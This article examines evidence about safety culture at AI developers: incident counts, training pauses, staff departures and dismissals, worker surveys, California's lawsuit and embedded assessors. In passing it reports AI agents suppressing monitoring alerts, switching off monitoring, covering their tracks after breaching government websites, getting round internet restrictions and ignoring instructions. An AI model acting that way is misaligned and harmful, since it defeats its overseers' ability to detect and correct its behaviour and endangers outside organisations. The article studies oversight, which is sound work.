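According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Anthropic had disclosed four incidents by mid-September, about a twentieth as many as OpenAI, but that ratio doesn't measure how careless the two companies are. Losing control of an agent in a test is a much broader category than breaking into an outside organisation. OpenAI may also have run more tests, or searched its records more thoroughly because a state was investigating it. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI follows it, the number of disclosed incidents should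 rise even if its models behave no worse.

Incident counts at AI developers also have a problem that hospital counts don't, because the AI agents involved in an incident may be able to tamper with the record of it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A security firm, Asymmetric Security, said that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. An AI developer may therefore have a short incident log because its agents behave well, because nobody looks for incidents, or because the agents have interfered with the log.

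Staged incidents could help estimate how many real ones go undetected, much as chart audits do for drug errors. If testers secretly plant 50 examples of misbehaviour and the company's monitoring catches 40, its detection rate is 80%, so 80 known incidents would suggest a true total of about 100. The total would be higher if agents hide real misbehaviour better than testers hide the staged kind.

### Paused training and a withheld model

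OpenAI's decisions to delay its own work are better evidence of its safety culture than its statements. In August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models with tools. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

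OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new version of its Astra model. According to The Standard, the company considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. OpenAI instead released a different model at a fifth of Astra's price.

Outsiders would learn most about a developer's safety culture from a case in which it withheld a model that would have sold well, because a careless company would be less willing to lose the revenue. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, so even a company with a poor culture might withhold one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a company with a good culture. Someone who initially thought the two cultures equally likely should then, on seeing the model withheld, put the chance of a good culture at 61 per cent. If customers would have been happy with the model, a company with a poor culture might withhold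 it only 10 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives 90 per cent.

The pauses are also weaker evidence because OpenAI was by then under intense public scrutiny and had already had a serious incident. A pause prompted by an engineer's doubt, before anything had gone wrong, would be more convincing, but outsiders are unlikely to hear about one. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. An assessor could ask whether it had written down what those safeguards had to achieve or had left managers to decide when they were confident.

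### David Robinson's account

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches. He left the company in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. Robinson argues that AI developers should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes much of the essay.

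A former OpenAI safety employee blamed a culture of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he also cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

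Much of this is a judgement about how much care is enough, but an outsider could check some of it. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He can't have known everyone in a company of thousands, but personnel records would show whether OpenAI employs such people. An assessor could also check whether testers delivered their final results before or after each launch.

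According to People Matters, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. These pauses do happen, but stopping after something has gone wrong is the reactive approach at the centre of Robinson's criticism.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He agreed that AI developers had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields, and thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 would no longer prevent serious incidents. His agreement was only partial, because he did not call the culture broken and he implied that the earlier practices had been adequate at the time.

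Still, Achiam's view is valuable because he stayed at OpenAI and so had more to lose by agreeing with Robinson than another former employee would. His willingness to say this in public also counts slightly in OpenAI's favour.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. Brundage then narrowed his complaint to shipping products with known flaws when this speeds up sales rather than learning. This narrower complaint is easier to test, because an assessor could list the flaws that staff knew about before each launch and ask what the company learned by releasing the model with them.

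### Three dismissals

In early October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, who soon identified themselves as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

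The dismissed researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him nothing in writing and no example of what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their statements and describes a letter they sent to the company's Safety and Security Committee.

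The dismissals are certain, and both sides connect them with outside evaluators, but they dispute the reason. The fact that all three people worked on safety is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, because any investigation into what staff told a safety organisation would mostly catch safety staff. It would be more useful to know how OpenAI treated people who shared similar information with, say, a chip supplier.

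The dismissals could damage OpenAI's safety climate even if the company is right about the reason. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If surveyed that week, he would presumably have given the company a high score for openness. As Wang feared, colleagues who have since seen him escorted out, without learning which rule he broke, may decide that it's safer not to talk to outsiders at all.

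OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules, with examples, on what staff may tell assessors. It needs some rules because developers won't let assessors in if confidential information leaks. California's SB 53 and the EU code's indicator on retaliation may not help much, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

### Why people who leave are not a sample

Robinson was one of several people to leave an AI developer with a public warning in 2026. Another was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. The number of such warnings is a product of three things:

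public critics = staff with serious concerns × chance that they leave × chance that they speak

Suppose one developer has 200 worried employees. In a year, 10 per cent of them leave, and a quarter of those who leave speak publicly. A second developer has 50 worried employees. In the same year, 20 per cent of them leave, and half of those who leave speak publicly. Each developer has five public critics, although the first has four times as many worried employees. Equity and exit agreements can change the share who leave and the share of leavers who speak publicly, even if employees' views stay the same.

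Earlier events at OpenAI show how different the people who leave can be from their colleagues. In November 2023, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* named eight people known for their concerns about safety who had since left, including Jan Leike, who said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At least four of the eight appeared not to have signed the letter, a much larger share than the 5 per cent of all staff who did not sign. Nobody could therefore estimate the average employee's opinion from theirs, although the eight may still be right and some colleagues may have signed because of pressure or money.

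Departures are more informative when we know how many people could have left. In 2024 former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI remained at the company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. If 18 per cent of staff leave in a typical year, a group of 30 should lose five or six people. If people left independently of one another, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 3 in 10,000.

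But departures are often related. This group lost two leaders, OpenAI disbanded their team, and some people moved to a competitor. The figures also come from a single critic. Even so, the loss of nearly half of a group needs an explanation, unlike a handful of resignations from the whole company.

People who talk to many current employees could correct for some of this selection, but they choose whom they talk to. Thezvi believes that Anthropic works harder on its safety culture than other developers do, and that the effort shows, especially among technical staff. He also says that people there seemed to think, in recent conversations, that they would muddle through because they were better at their jobs than their rivals. These are impressions from an unknown number of conversations.

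### The survey in which 82 per cent stayed silent

A proper survey could reach the staff who stay. In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, published a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 54 per cent had done so more than once. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was a reason given by 42 per cent, and fear of losing equity by 40 per cent.

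These results would be alarming if they described frontier developers, but we can't tell whether they do. The article's headline and key takeaways give neither the number of respondents nor how the agency found them. The "AI workers" whose silence the 82 per cent figure measures might train frontier models or add chatbots to shopping websites.

The question covered "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, while the headline mentions only safety, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82 per cent. The question also seems to cover a person's whole time in the job, so keeping quiet once, years ago, would be enough to count.

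A large sample would not be enough, because people choose whether to take part. If 60 per cent of AI workers had ever kept quiet, and they were three times as likely to answer as the rest, 82 per cent of respondents would be people who had kept quiet, whatever the sample size.

Marketing agencies often publish surveys to attract press coverage, and alarming figures attract more. The result could still be accurate, but the agency's motive is a reason to ask how it ran the survey. Until readers know how it recruited respondents, they have no sound basis for using the figure to estimate how often staff at OpenAI or Anthropic stay silent.

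AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, is running a more transparent survey. It names the six developers whose staff can take part, and Coventry University's ethics board has approved the questions. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only staff at these companies should be able to answer. AIWI promises not to rank the companies, so staff have less reason to make their employer look good or bad.

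The survey's design still has weaknesses. People choose whether to take part, and AIWI's policy aims may attract those who share them. Respondents needn't name their employer, which protects them but limits what the results can show about any one company. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" in one place on the site but describes monitoring metadata about how people complete the survey in another, which could worry the people whose answers matter most.

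### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents get into other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a community or many people.

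Bonta made culture central to his public case. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from the system's instructions or goals) seriously, had published technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards.

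No court has ruled on the claims. The attorney general is trying to win a case and chose evidence against OpenAI, so the complaint is not a balanced assessment. Pusateri's point about other developers is relevant, because a problem that all developers share is weaker evidence about the culture of any one of them. But it is not a complete defence, because they could all have a poor culture.

The lawsuit may matter more for the evidence it produces than for Bonta's assessment of OpenAI's culture. In a US civil case, each side can usually demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. That could reveal whether anyone warned managers before July and how the managers replied. If OpenAI settles first, much of this evidence could stay private. The court could also decide both claims without ruling on culture, since they concern what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

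### What the embedded assessors may see

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

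| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; no publication of results on internal-only models |
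| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see material that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But none of the agreements covers culture. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If Apollo finds that the safeguards work, that won't show whether an engineer who doubted them could have delayed a launch.

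In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that the access falls far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else.

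OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Evidence about culture depends heavily on who is interviewed. Suppose 5 per cent of the relevant staff have seen a manager ignore a warning. If an assessor interviews 20 people at random, the chance of reaching at least one of them is 64 per cent. If the company chooses the 20, nobody can calculate the chance, and it may be close to zero.

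Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can check a technical claim by testing the model. But if an engineer says that her manager told her to drop a concern, the only other evidence may be a Slack message that Apollo can't read. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

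Transluce has negotiated a similar safeguard that could produce evidence about culture. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A company that grants most requests, including awkward ones, is behaving differently from one that grants only the easy ones. Readers would need to see the requests, because assessors who expect a refusal may not ask. The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can compare them with the public version.

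Less is publicly known about how Anthropic will carry out its pledge. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic is using AI to speed up its own research. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The developers decided which of that information METR could publish.

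This work covers models, monitoring and the pace of research, not culture. Transluce plans to describe the conditions it works under at OpenAI using a published standard called AEF-1. If assessors at Anthropic did the same, readers could at least compare how much each company had let its assessors see.
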